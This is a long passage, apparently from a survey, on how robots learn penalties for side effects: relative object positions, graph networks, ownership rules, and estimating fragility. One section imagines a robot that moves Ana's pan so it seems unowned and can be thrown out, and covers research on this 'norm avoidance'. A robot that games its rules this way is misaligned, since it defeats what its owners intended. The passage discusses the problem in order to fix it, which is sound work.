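Sharing g across objects doesn't settle how to describe an object's position. Suppose the robot should keep its hand at least 20 cm from a vase that stands 2 m along the counter. If the penalty depends only on the hand's absolute position, the robot learns to avoid the stretch from 1.8 to 2.2 m. When Ana moves the vase to 3 m, the robot keeps avoiding the empty stretch and may hit the vase. Adding the vase's absolute position to the inputs lets the robot learn the right rule, but it needs examples in many places to learn that only the difference between the two positions matters. If the input is that difference, a hand 10 cm left of the vase has the same description anywhere on the counter.

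The scoring function in Ngui and colleagues' robot uses the hand's position relative to each object, its distance to the object's center, and its distance to the edge of the area the object covers. Moving a vase 30 cm to the right changes the vase's values exactly as moving the hand 30 cm to the left would, so a person can teach the robot by moving either one.

Giving g only positions relative to the hand also removes a shortcut, because g then cannot represent "on the left shelf". But if Ana does care about the shelf, the robot can't learn that unless the shelf is among the attributes, as it is in her kitchen.

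Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect on policies for 13 Atari games. They trained a transformer, which handles objects as an unordered set, and an ordinary network with a slot for each object. Both networks took lists of objects as input, with either absolute positions and velocities or the same quantities relative to an anchor, usually the player's figure. Each version had five training runs of 40 million frames. The scores below are on a scale where 1 is about human level, and the losses are for changes the agents had not met in training.

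| | Absolute positions | Relative positions |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, score | 0.54 | 1.10 |
| Network with slots, score | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Transformer, loss when the whole scene shifts | 50% | about 1% |
| Network with slots, loss when the whole scene shifts | 44% | 5% |
| Transformer, loss on modified games | 30% | 4% |
| Network with slots, loss on modified games | 62% | 7% |

Shifting the whole scene doesn't change the relative inputs, so the small losses in the right-hand column of those two rows are chance variation. An agent that learned from the raw image scored 0.69 and lost 88% when the scene shifted. Derstroff and colleagues also shuffled the order of the objects in the list. The transformer lost nothing, while the network with slots lost 85–93% whether its positions were relative or absolute. A penalty therefore needs both relative positions and independence from order, because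 they solve separate problems.

The choice of anchor also matters. In a simulated game of tag, an agent had to catch a target among moving distractors. It made 22.4 catches with its own figure as the anchor and 20.7 with the target. With a fixed landmark it made 1.4, close to the 1.8 it made with absolute positions, because measuring from a fixed point only adds a constant to every position. With a distractor as the anchor it made 0.7. For a side-effect penalty, the robot's hand is a reasonable anchor until the robot picks up a long tray, whose far edge can hit a vase half a meter from the hand. All these agents received the true positions of the objects, which a robot with a camera would have to estimate.

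### Objects that matter together

Some harms depend on two objects together. An open cup and a laptop are each harmless alone, but Ana would rather not have them next to each other. None of the three pooling methods can express this if each object has a single score.

Suppose the cup and the laptop can each be on the desk or on the shelf. The two arrangements that put them together should cost 10, and the two that keep them apart should cost nothing. With a sum, the costs of the two harmful arrangements add up to

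g(cup on desk) + g(laptop on desk) + g(cup on shelf) + g(laptop on shelf)

and so do the costs of the two harmless ones. If the harmful arrangements cost 10 each, the harmless ones cost 10 on average. A maximum fails because whichever object has the score of 10 when both are on the desk also appears in one of the harmless arrangements. A soft maximum fails for the same reason as the sum, since it is a sum of exponentials inside a logarithm. In every case, at least one harmless arrangement costs 10 or more.

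Designers can sometimes get around this with an extra input. Ngui and colleagues add the attributes of whatever the robot is carrying to every object's description, so that g can penalize approaching a laptop with an open cup in hand. That doesn't help with a cup that somebody has already put down next to the laptop. A graph network is a more general solution, because it lets information pass between objects before the scoring:

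1. Each object starts with a list of numbers that describes it.
2. For every pair of objects, a shared function computes a "message" from the two descriptions and, usually, their relative position.
3. Each object's description is combined with the sum of its messages to give a new description.
4. The network pools the new descriptions and computes the cost.

*Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) uses this design to predict a task reward:

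eᵢ = node( sᵢ, Σ edge(sᵢ, sⱼ) ),  r = MLP( Σ eᵢ )

Here sᵢ is the original description of object i, the first sum runs over all other objects j, and MLP is an ordinary neural network. For the cup, "edge" could be 1 if the cup is open and the other object is a laptop within 20 cm, and 0 otherwise. "Node" could multiply the result by 10. Closing the cup or moving the laptop away brings the cost back to 0. The same two functions apply to every object and pair, so the cost still doesn't depend on the order of the list and can still be computed for any number of objects.

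Ngui and colleagues built two graph networks as alternatives to their separate scorer. Both have a node for the robot's hand, one for the center of each object and eight for the corners of the area that object covers, and compute the cost from the hand's node. One network passes messages between nodes twice and the other once. After one round, the hand's node has information about the cup and the laptop, but their nodes had no information about each other when they sent their messages. A second round lets information about the relation between two other objects reach the hand's node.

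This flexibility requires more computation, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of objects, from 66 pairs for 12 objects to 4,950 for 100. It also allows more wrong rules to fit the same answers. Suppose the vase and the cup stand side by side and the box stands alone. If a rule can mention a neighbor's four attributes as well as an object's own, there are 255 possible "and" rules instead of 15, and all 255 fit Ana's answers. One of them penalizes moving an object only if it is red and stands next to something fragile. A graph network can also reconstruct absolute positions by using a large object, such as a table, as a landmark. Ngui and colleagues designed the one-round version partly to discourage this. In their tests, both versions penalized too wide an area around a laptop.

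*GORDON* (2026) learns a reward from demonstrations by passing messages over a graph of the scene, whereas earlier object-based rewards used a list of bounding boxes with no relations between them. It gives extra weight to objects whose changes indicate progress on the task. This suits a task reward, but a side-effect penalty must also track objects that should stay unchanged, such as a vase that never moves in a good demonstration.

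### More objects and new combinations

A rule that depends only on each object's own attributes should carry over to a scene with more objects. Mathew, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules*, using policies for a game in which an agent sorts pieces of various colors and shapes into four buckets. The agent isn't told the rule and learns only whether the game accepts each move, which is similar to learning from Ana's approval. The agent trained on boards with 9 pieces, each described by its own list of color, shape and position, then played on boards with 16.

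The network's error rate rose for most rules. The rise was fairly modest when the right bucket depended on a piece's color or shape, and often much larger when the rule required taking the pieces in a certain order. A rule about order depends on which other pieces are on the board, so adding pieces changes the problem. The network also kept each piece in a numbered slot, and nothing in its design made it independent of the order of the slots.

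Mathew and colleagues trained another version on a map of the board with a separate layer for each color and shape. When they tested it with pieces on squares that had been empty throughout training, its error rate typically rose from 25–35% to 55–75%. The two versions were tested on different changes, so these results can't show which description generalizes better. A transfer test gives a fairer comparison because both versions faced the same task. After practice on two simple rules, the version with object lists learned a combination of them in about a fifth of the usual number of moves, while the version with the map gained little.

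Another problem is that the wine glass has a combination of attributes that Ana has never judged. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) tests how well classifiers answer questions about new combinations in computer-generated images. In one of its three visual worlds, every object has a shape, a size and a material, which gives 192 combinations. The researchers kept 20% of these for testing and trained the classifiers on 80%, 40% or 20% of the total, always with 40,000 images. One set of classifiers received the output of a standard image encoder, which describes an image as 256 patches. The other received the output of an object-centric encoder, which condenses those patches into seven slots, roughly one for each object and one for the background. The table gives the accuracy on new combinations in this world.

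| Combinations in training | Small classifier, patches | Small classifier, objects | Larger classifier, patches | Larger classifier, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69.5% | 76.5% | 85.4% | 82.5% |
| 40% | 58.8% | 71.1% | 70.3% | 73.3% |
| 20% | 50.0% | 55.6% | 55.4% | 55.5% |

Dividing the image into objects helped the small classifier considerably, but with the larger one the advantage shrank or reversed. In the other two worlds, the object-centric encoder never gained more than 1.6 percentage points, even with the small classifier. The case for an object-centric encoder is strongest when computing power or data is scarce, and data is scarce for a household robot with only a handful of answers.

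Kapl and colleagues also trained a classifier on the true properties of every object, so it didn't have to identify them from images. Its accuracy on new combinations was almost 100% after training on 80% of the possible combinations, but struggled to reach 80% after training on 20%. A learner given a perfect list of each object's attributes may therefore still treat a new combination incorrectly. Variety in the training data helped more than quantity. Nearly all the models did at least as well with about 16,000 images from the most varied training set as with all 40,000 from the set with half as many combinations.

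## Ownership and other relations as rules

So far, "owned" has been one of four yes/no attributes, like "red". But ownership is a relation between a thing and a person, and a prohibition can depend on both. If Ana has a housemate, Ben, the robot might be free to move Ben's things but not hers. A graph network can learn such distinctions, but it encodes them in functions that are hard to inspect. The alternative is to store each prohibition as a logical rule that people can read and correct.

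Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built a robot that learns such rules. In their notation, one of them is

forbid trash if ownedBy any

The rule applies to whatever object the robot is about to throw away, and "any" means any person the robot knows of. The robot may do anything that no rule forbids.

The rule doesn't mention types, colors or shapes. If Ana buys a pasta machine and the robot has never seen one, the robot only has to find out that the machine is hers for the rule to forbid throwing it away. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (Golivand, Shindo and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the main advantage of learning with relations, since a rule about "any object X" covers any number of unseen objects. Cho and colleagues also learned logical formulas, but each condition compares one fixed entry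 in the robot's list of measurements with a threshold, so a new object would need new entries.

The robot is often unsure who owns something. Suppose Alexis is the only person it knows, and it is 75% sure that a wallet is hers. There is then a 0.75 probability that the rule forbids throwing the wallet away, and the robot obeys the rule if this probability is above a threshold the user has chosen. A planner that uses penalties could instead multiply 0.75 by a penalty of 10 to get an expected penalty of 7.5, and take up to seven extra steps to avoid the action.

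### Learning a rule from permissions

The robot learns from permissions, which are statements that a particular action on a particular object is forbidden or allowed. It has one procedure for each kind:

- **A forbidden example that no rule covers.** The robot starts with an empty rule, which forbids the action on everything. It then adds conditions, looking for a rule that still covers the new example but as few allowed examples as possible.
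- **An allowed example that a rule forbids.** The robot looks for a narrower version of that rule that includes the new example but as few forbidden examples as possible. It then subtracts this narrower version from the rule.

Suppose Ana has allowed the robot to move the blue plastic box and now forbids it to move her vase. A rule with no conditions would forbid moving the box too, so the robot adds a condition. "Fragile", "owned", "red" and "on the left shelf" all exclude the box, so the search could pick any of them. If it picks "red", the rule also forbids moving the cup.

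Ana then allows it to move the red sponge. The robot might now consider "red and not owned", which covers the sponge but neither the vase nor the cup. Subtracting this leaves "red and owned". When Ana forbids it to move her steel pan, which isn't red, the robot starts again from an empty rule and finds "owned". This makes "red and owned" redundant, so the robot deletes it, leaving "forbid moving if owned".

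The result depends partly on luck. If the robot had subtracted "red and not fragile" instead, it would have kept "red and fragile" as a second rule and would not move a red wine glass that nobody owned.

People can also state a rule directly. Tan and colleagues' robot narrows a stated rule to fit earlier permissions but doesn't widen it. Somebody who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean only while they are using it, but almost never means that the robot shouldn't touch anybody's stuff.

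### Working out who owns what

A rule about ownership is useful only if the robot knows who owns what. People tell it who owns some objects, and it predicts the owners of the others from each object's position, its color, and how recently each person handled it. It uses kernel logistic regression, which gives more weight to objects with known owners that resemble the new one. It makes a separate prediction for each person, so the probabilities for one object can add up to more than 100%, which allows for joint ownership.

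A prohibition is further evidence. If the robot knows that it mustn't throw away owned things, and somebody stops it from throwing away a scarf, the scarf probably belongs to someone. Tan and colleagues calculate this with Bayes' rule:

P(owned by A | forbidden) = P(forbidden | owned by A) · P(owned by A) / P(forbidden)

Suppose the robot assigns a 40% probability that the scarf is Ana's and a 20% probability that it is Ben's. If we treat these as independent, the probability that at least one of them owns it, and so that the rule forbids throwing it away, is 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52. After the robot is told not to throw the scarf away, the probability for Ana rises to 0.4 / 0.52 = 77% and the probability for Ben to 0.2 / 0.52 = 38%.

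If the robot also had a rule against throwing away red things and the scarf were red, it could learn nothing about the owner from the prohibition. The probability of the prohibition would be 1 whoever owned the scarf, so the probability that Ana owns it would stay at 40%. A robot that has wrongly learned the rule about red things therefore also misses evidence about ownership.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose the robot has learned "owned", but Ana objects to moving fragile things. When she forbids it to move a wine glass that belongs to nobody, the robot could revise the rule or conclude that somebody owns the glass. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the principled solution is to infer rules and owners jointly from a prior over rules, but they had no principled way to choose that prior. Their robot looks for new rules only if more than 10% of the permissions people have given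 it conflict with its current rules. With 20 permissions, it would respond to the first two prohibitions on unowned fragile things by wrongly inferring that they have owners, and would reconsider the rule at the third.

To limit the damage, the robot doesn't use owners it has inferred from prohibitions when it learns new rules. Otherwise, a wrong rule could produce evidence that seems to confirm it.

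*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) puts a prior on rules. In its simulated world, agents gather apples, and each agent has its own territory. One possible rule forbids entering a cell with apples in another agent's territory. An agent that sees others leave such apples alone assigns the rule a higher probability, much as a learner infers a constraint when a person gives up reward. But the territories are visibly marked, so the agents don't have to infer who owns what while learning the rules.

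### Twenty blocks and three people

Tan and colleagues tested their system in a simulation with 20 colored blocks and three simulated people. Each person owned five blocks, and five belonged to nobody. Blocks with the same owner were close together, and owners handled their own blocks about a hundred times as often as other people did. Each block had one of four colors at random, so color gave no information about ownership. The robot had to learn three rules:

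- Don't throw away a block that belongs to anyone.
- Don't pick up a block that belongs to person 2.
- Don't collect a red block.

The table shows how often the learned rules were right about whether an action was forbidden, averaged over the three actions and 100 trials.

| What the robot knew about owners | All permissions given | Half | A quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners known for certain | 0.995 | 0.945 | 0.787 |
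| Owners known with 40–80% certainty | 0.889 | 0.842 | 0.761 |
| No rules, everything allowed | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.583 |

The 0.995 mainly shows that the rules could fit the data, since the robot had already received the permissions for every block. The other columns include blocks it had no permissions for. A quarter of the permissions covers only five blocks, and the probability that none of the five is red is 0.75⁵, or 24%. In trials where none was red, the robot had no example of a block it mustn't collect.

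Tan and colleagues also compared the learned rules with the true ones. When the robot knew the owners for certain and had at least half of the permissions, the two generally meant much the same. With less data or uncertain owners, their meanings often differed considerably. Tan and colleagues expected this, because many different rules can fit a few examples. The robot's rules could refer to the area an object was in as well as its owner. It could therefore easily have learned a rule about one corner of the table instead of a rule about person 2, and that rule would have scored well only until somebody moved the blocks.

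The robot's task was then to either collect or throw away every block, except where a rule forbade it. It started without any rules or known owners, and a simulated instructor corrected each mistake.

| Task | Mistakes with learning | Mistakes if the robot allowed everything |
|---|---|---|
| Collect all the blocks | 6.30 | 8.75 |
| Throw all the blocks away | 6.32 | 15 |

Learning prevented more than half of the mistakes in the second task but only about a quarter in the first, where fewer blocks were off limits. The instructor also corrected the robot when it wrongly left a block alone. Such corrections are realistic if somebody has asked for every block, but a person in a kitchen may never notice that the robot is avoiding a sponge.

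### Position as evidence and as a shortcut

In this simulation, color had nothing to do with who owned a block, but it was the reason for one of the three prohibitions. In a video of the real robot, a Baxter, color was evidence of ownership. A user stopped the robot from throwing away a red object by saying "No Baxter, that's mine!" The robot then left the other red objects alone because it correctly predicted that they belonged to the same person.

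In Ana's kitchen, an object's position is similarly informative about ownership but not about fragility. Of the 40 objects in her household, 20 belong to somebody, 10 are fragile and 8 are on the left shelf. Suppose that 7 of the 8 objects on the shelf belong to somebody, but only the vase and the cup are fragile. Learning that an object is on the shelf then raises the probability that it belongs to somebody from 50% to 88%, but leaves the probability that it is fragile at 25%. Being on the shelf coincided with fragility in Ana's answers only because the robot happened to ask about the two fragile objects there.

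Whether a feature is spurious depends on which property the penalty is meant to track. If Ana objects to the robot moving fragile things, the shelf is a spurious feature, and removing position from the robot's inputs would prevent a shortcut. But if she objects to it moving people's belongings, the shelf is good evidence of which things those are, so removing position would make owners harder to identify.

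Even when an object's position helps a robot predict who owns it, the rule should refer to the owner and not the position. If Ben moves Ana's pan from the left shelf to the floor, the pan is still hers, but a robot with a rule against moving things on the left shelf would no longer leave it alone. A robot with a rule about ownership would lose only one piece of evidence about whose pan it is, and if Ana had told it that the pan was hers, it would rely on that instead of its prediction.

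### Borrowed, shared and unclaimed things

Recent use is weaker evidence of ownership in a real household than in the simulation with blocks, because people borrow and share. *Whose Is This?* (Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of inferring ownership over a simulated week in a family of three, with 34 objects. One baseline, a simplified stand-in for Tan and colleagues' full system, names the last person who used an object as its owner. Another names the most frequent user.

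Hashimoto and colleagues' own method gives a language model each person's role and occupation, a summary of who has used the object, and information about nearby and similar-looking objects. The model scores each person as a possible owner. If the scores leave too much doubt, the robot asks. The table shows how often each method named exactly the right set of owners.

| Method | Used only by the owner | Sometimes borrowed | Shared | All objects |
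|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last user | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.111 | 0.588 |
| Most frequent user | 1.000 | 0.733 | 0.111 | 0.647 |
| Language model with questions | 0.980 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.988 |

The two baselines can name only one person, so they were bound to do badly on shared objects. But most of the language model's advantage came from asking questions. Without them it scored 0.574 overall, slightly below the last-user rule. When allowed to ask, it averaged 28.4 questions about 34 objects, close to one per object. Without the usage history it asked 32.5 questions, about four more, and its final accuracy was still 0.988.

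*COOL* (Huber, Hammele and Pirk, 2026) infers ownership from observation alone. The robot keeps a record of who did what with each object, and a vision-language model works out the owner from that record each time somebody asks. Using or picking up an object counts for more than being near it. Because the robot doesn't store a fixed owner, its answer can change when an object changes hands. On three hours of sitcom footage, it answered 84% of 30 ownership questions correctly. This fell to 50% when Huber and colleagues deliberately mixed up half of the identities. In one office, a real robot found the right person's belongings in nine or ten of ten runs per task, including after somebody had moved them. Huber and colleagues say that ownership remains uncertain when people borrow, move or only briefly handle an object.

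Neither test shows whether a robot can recognize that an object belongs to nobody, which it must do to apply "owned by anyone". In Hashimoto and colleagues' test, every object in the household had at least one owner. Huber and colleagues' system can name a person or answer "shared" or "unknown", but "unknown" could describe either an empty box or a keepsake that Ana hasn't touched for a year. A robot that treats "unknown" as owned will never throw out the box, but one that treats it as unowned may throw out the keepsake.

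### What the rules leave out

A rule can use only the predicates (basic properties and relations) that somebody has supplied. Tan and colleagues' robot had predicates for owner, color, area and other things a robot can readily perceive. If "fragile" isn't among them, the robot has to approximate it with the rest, which brings back the shortcuts. Golivand and colleagues note that relational methods usually assume somebody has provided this background knowledge in symbolic form. Their own system extracts objects from Atari images but still describes them with predicates such as "left of ladder".

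Tan and colleagues' robot can handle exceptions to a rule by storing permissions for single objects, so it could use all of Blake's possessions except his favorite pencil. But its rules can't include time limits, so it can't represent that Ben may use Ana's pan until Friday. Oldenburg and Tan's rules include obligations with deadlines, such as cleaning a polluted river within 20 steps, and the same form could express a duty to return something. Software agents face similar questions about files, although a computer usually records who owns each one.

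A rule about ownership also stops applying when ownership changes, which people can exploit. Later in Tan and colleagues' video, the robot refuses a second user's request to throw away an object that belongs to the first user. The second user then claims to be the sole owner and repeats the request, and the robot throws the object away.

### Changing the facts behind a rule

A robot might find a similar way around its rules. Suppose it earns a reward for each object it clears away, and it may move Ana's pan but not throw it out. While the pan is on her shelf, the robot is 75% sure that it is hers. If the robot predicts ownership from an object's current position, carrying the pan to a pile of empty boxes by the door might lower that figure to 40%. If the rule applies only above 50%, the robot could then throw the pan away without breaking the rule. Tan and colleagues' tests did not reward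 such a plan, but an agent that maximizes long-term reward could discover it.

Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, studies a closely related problem he calls "norm avoidance". An agent avoids a norm if it obeys the norm's wording but defeats its purpose, for example by deliberately creating the conditions for an exception. In one of his examples, a tram may exceed the speed limit only if it is behind schedule, so it waits at a stop to pick up more passengers and then speeds. During COVID-19 lockdowns, some people reportedly adopted dogs so they would be allowed to go outside.

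Alcaraz's remedy is to track who caused the exception. He considers an agent responsible if it could have chosen another action that made the exception less likely. In the simplest version, the agent first minimizes outright violations. Among the remaining options, it minimizes how often it uses exceptions it caused, and only then maximizes reward. The tram would be allowed to speed after a delay caused by a blocked track, but not after a delay it caused itself.

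Alcaraz compared three versions of this remedy on six test cases. An agent that only maximized reward behaved correctly in one of them, while the three versions behaved correctly in four, five and six. The two better versions also need information about which states achieve the agent's goals. The cases are tiny and have no randomness, and Alcaraz himself decided what counted as correct.

All three versions need a signal that a norm has stopped applying. A tram's timetable can easily provide one. In the kitchen, the robot would have to notice that it became less confident that Ana owns the pan because it had moved the pan, not because she had given it away. Alcaraz also leaves open what to do when agents cooperate. One robot could carry the pan to the pile for its own reasons, and another, which had never seen it on Ana's shelf, could throw it out.

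## Recognizing fragility and other properties in unfamiliar objects

A robot that can estimate who owns a pan still has to work out whether a glass will break. The table of Ana's objects lists the clear wine glass as fragile, but a robot in a real kitchen has no such table. A penalty on fragile things protects the glass only if the robot can identify it as fragile.

The robot may therefore have attached the penalty to the wrong property, or it may have the right property but the wrong value for it, for example because it mistook the glass for plastic. Suppose Ana objects to the robot moving fragile things, so the right penalty is 10.

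| Error | Penalty is on | Robot's record of the wine glass | Penalty for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | fragile | fragile, not red | 10 |
| Wrong property | red | fragile, not red | 0 |
| Wrong value | fragile | not fragile, not red | 0 |
| Both | red | not fragile, red (it is full of red wine) | 10 |

The two single errors lead to the same behavior. Somebody can tell them apart by manually correcting the robot's record to mark the glass as fragile. This raises the penalty to 10 if only the value was wrong, and changes nothing if the penalty is on red. When both errors occur together, they can cancel out while the wine is still in the glass.

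The remedies also differ. Almost anyone can say whether a wine glass breaks easily, so engineers can train the part that recognizes fragility on other people's labels. They can then save Ana's few answers for the penalty, since only she knows what she objects to. A network that maps an image directly to a penalty has no separate record of fragility to correct, and has to learn both what is fragile and what Ana objects to from her answers.

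A wrong value can also spoil what the robot learns next. If it mistakes the wine glass for plastic, it records "no" for all four attributes, as it does for the blue plastic box. Ana approved of moving the box but objects to moving the glass, so no rule about those four attributes fits both answers. The robot could instead treat her objection as evidence about the glass, as Tan and colleagues' robot does with owners. Suppose it initially gives the glass a 30% chance of being fragile, and expects Ana to object every time it moves a fragile object and 10% of the time otherwise. Her objection raises the probability that the glass is fragile to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 81%. As with owners, though, a penalty on the wrong property would lead the robot to change correct records.

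### Where the values come from

The simplest method is for a person to enter every object's attributes by hand. This is accurate, but it doesn't cover a glass that Ana buys tomorrow. A list of attributes for each type of object covers more, but if it records every wine glass as made of glass, it is wrong about the plastic ones Ana takes on picnics. A classifier trained on labeled photographs can predict the attributes of an individual object. So can a vision-language model, which takes an image and a written question and produces a written answer.

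The best-known dataset for this purpose is PhysObjects, which Gao, Sarkar and colleagues built from images of household objects (*Physically Grounded Vision-Language Models for Robotic Manipulation*, 2023). It has 39,600 labels from paid annotators and 417,000 that the researchers generated automatically from object categories. To label fragility, the annotators compared two objects and chose the one they would handle more carefully to avoid breaking it, rather than rating each object on a scale.

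To learn from these comparisons, Gao and colleagues asked a model called InstructBLIP "Is this object fragile?" and computed a score for each object o:

s(o) = p(yes) / p(no)

They then fitted these scores to the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model, as Tien and colleagues did with rewards. Here the probability that an annotator picks object 1 over object 2 is s(1) / (s(1) + s(2)).

If the model gives the vase 80% for "yes" and 10% for "no", the vase's score is 8. If it gives the wine glass 60% and 20%, the glass's score is 3, and the model predicts that 8 in 11 annotators would call the vase more fragile.

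The comparisons don't determine where "fragile" begins. Scores of 0.8 and 0.3 would give the same 8 in 11, but under the model "no" would now be the more likely answer for both objects. A yes/no penalty needs a cutoff, and Ana's answers about the vase and the box only show that it lies between the two.

The table shows accuracy on objects not used in training. The first column gives results for a language model that was given 128 labeled examples and the names of the test objects' categories, but no images.

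| Property | Category name only | InstructBLIP before training | After training on PhysObjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragility | 64.9% | 78.4% | 94.6% |
| Material | 73.9% | 67.1% | 84.6% |
| Mass | 73.3% | 62.2% | 80.0% |
| Contents of a container | 50.9% | 35.1% | 83.3% |
| Can carry liquid | 92.2% | 59.4% | 87.5% |

The apparently large improvement for fragility comes from a small test. It started with 57 pairs, and Gao and colleagues dropped those that the annotators judged equal or didn't agree on. The published percentages match an improvement from 29 to 35 correct answers out of 37. When the researchers changed the question to "Is this object easily breakable?", the trained model's accuracy fell to 83.8%, which is four more mistakes. People also find these comparisons hard, as all three annotators agreed on only 53% of the fragility pairs.

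The test objects were kept out of training, but Gao and colleagues made sure that each category appeared in both training and testing where possible. The result therefore shows that the model can judge an unfamiliar mug after training on other mugs. It is much weaker evidence that the model can judge a kind of object that the training data didn't include.

The automatic labels show how categories can act as a shortcut. Gao and colleagues labeled every wine glass as made of glass, and later had to correct a similar rule that all keys are metal. In one of their test scenes, the object detector called a plastic cup a "water glass". A robot that relied on that name would handle the cup with great care, which is only a nuisance. If the detector made the reverse mistake about Ana's wine glass, the glass would lose its penalty. Leaving out all 417,000 automatic labels did not change the fragility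 accuracy in the table, so they added little to what the model could already do.

### Newer tests

In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) come close to testing in isolation whether models misjudge objects' properties. They gave models a picture of several objects and a written rule, such as a limit on how much the robot can lift, then asked the models to point to the objects the rule allows. Some of the rules concern fragility, which the model has to judge by sight. Because the rule is written out, the model doesn't have to guess which property matters. It can still fail by misunderstanding the rule, but much of the difficulty is in judging the objects' properties from the picture.

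On 164 pairs of rules and pictures, the leading models of September 2025 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google pointed to at least one forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases. The measure counts only these mistakes, so a model that pointed to nothing would get a perfect score. The most common mistakes concerned what the robot's gripper could hold. Later models may well do better.

More computation before answering helped, especially for small models. Jindal and colleagues also trained a robotics model on 200 more examples that required it to list every object in the picture and mark each one as allowed or forbidden before answering. This model had fewer violations than any other model. The procedure resembles a cost function that scores each object separately, except that the steps are in words.

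Both of these tests compare a model with people who looked at the same pictures, which were computer-generated in the second test. Neither test checked the answers by breaking the objects. Researchers can check estimates of mass by weighing the object. *PhysQuantAgent* (2026) introduces videos of real objects with measured masses, and describes current vision-language models as unreliable at estimating mass. The models' estimates improved considerably when researchers added visual aids to the image, such as an indication of scale and a generated cross-section of the object. *PhysVGGT* (2026) instead trains a dedicated model on 8,213 household objects from a shopping catalogue. It keeps 100 objects aside to test mass, and tests friction and hardness on real scenes from a different source, which is a harder test than new objects from the same catalogue.

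*AutoPhyX* (2026) gives three reasons why asking a vision-language model for exact physical values works badly. The model lacks accurate knowledge of physics, its answers vary widely between attempts, and objects that look identical can have completely different properties. Asking several times helps with the second problem but not the third, because a plastic cup that looks like glass will look the same on every attempt.

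### What a camera can't show

A robot can find out some properties by looking, but for others it has to touch the object or ask someone.

| Property | How the robot can find out | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Color, shape, position | Look | Poor light, or wine in a clear glass |
| Material, fragility | Look, then tap or press gently | Plastic that looks like glass |
| Mass, friction, hardness | Lift, push or press | A thing's size and appearance |
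| Contents of a closed container | Lift, tilt or open it | A label left over from earlier contents |
| Owner, sentimental value, whether someone still needs it | Ask, or watch what people do | Almost any physical property |

Gao and colleagues left friction out of PhysObjects because it is hard to judge without interacting with an object. Other groups use touch and force sensors. *Robotic Perception with a Large Tactile-Vision-Language Model for Physical Property Inference* (2025) describes one earlier system that predicts hardness and roughness from images made by a touch sensor, and another in which GPT-4V estimated a liquid's viscosity from a graph of force readings.

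A test can be worthwhile even if it takes time. Suppose the robot gives the wine glass a 30% chance of being fragile, so the expected penalty for moving it is 3, and going around it takes four extra steps. Without a test, the robot moves the glass. If a gentle tap takes one step and always reveals the material, the robot can tap first and go around only if it finds glass. Counting each step as a penalty of 1, the expected penalty is then 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.2, which is less than 3. However, the tap has to be harmless, and the only conclusive test for fragility destroys the object.

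A robot can't find out who owns a glass, or whether it was a wedding present, by tapping it. These social facts depend on people's histories and agreements, so two identical glasses can have different owners. Watching who uses an object provides some evidence, as the work on predicting owners shows. Gao and colleagues leave what they call social reasoning to future work, and give the example of deciding what a robot may move off a table while cleaning. Ana's robot has to answer a similar question.

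### Taking the prohibition from a language model

So far the robot has used a model only to fill in property values, and has learned from Ana which property matters. It could also ask a language model what to avoid in the first place. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, built a system in which GPT-4o decides, for example, that a robot arm shouldn't carry a cup of water above a laptop. The system works as follows:

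1. Cameras build a three-dimensional map of the scene, and a vision model gives each object a name from a fixed list of categories.
2. For every object in the scene and each of 12 spatial relations, such as "above" or "around", GPT-4o answers whether the object in the robot's hand would be unsafe there. It answers several times, and the majority decides.
3. Further questions determine whether the robot should slow down near each object and whether it may tilt what it is holding.
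4. The system turns the answers into regions that the hand may not enter. For "above the laptop", it extends the laptop's shape upward beyond the robot's reach.
5. A safety filter changes the robot's commands as little as possible to keep the hand out of those regions.

If the robot is holding a dry sponge instead of a cup, the region above the laptop is open.

Brunke and colleagues compared GPT-4o's answers with a list of more than 50 constraints that they considered correct. When asked about one relation at a time, GPT-4o produced 99% of the constraints on the list, but only 60% of its answers were on it, and the rest were unnecessary. When asked for everything at once, it produced 78% of the list, and only 29% of its answers were on it. The researchers had adjusted the wording of their questions until the answers on this same list were accurate enough, so the figures might be lower for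 new objects.

The filter enforced GPT-4o's constraints very well. In a scene with a laptop and books, a person steering the arm as it held a cup of water broke a constraint 59% of the time with no filter, 42% with a filter that only prevented collisions, and never with the full system. These figures measure only whether the robot stayed within the constraints, so the comparison with the list is the only evidence that the constraints were right.

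A robot that takes its rule from a language model also has to recognize properties. GPT-4o works from the objects' names, so if the vision model labels the laptop as a book, the robot will apply the rule for books. The robot also has to detect whether the cup contains water, and InstructBLIP was worst at recognizing the contents of containers before it was trained on PhysObjects.

### Written rules for robots

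Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, described in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), tests this kind of general knowledge on a larger scale. For one part, the researchers started with ordinary pictures of homes and offices. A model proposed a dangerous change to each picture, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and an image generator made the change. The model then wrote instructions for a robot in that scene, some harmless and some not, and people voted on which were undesirable. Other parts use hospital injury reports and ethical dilemmas.

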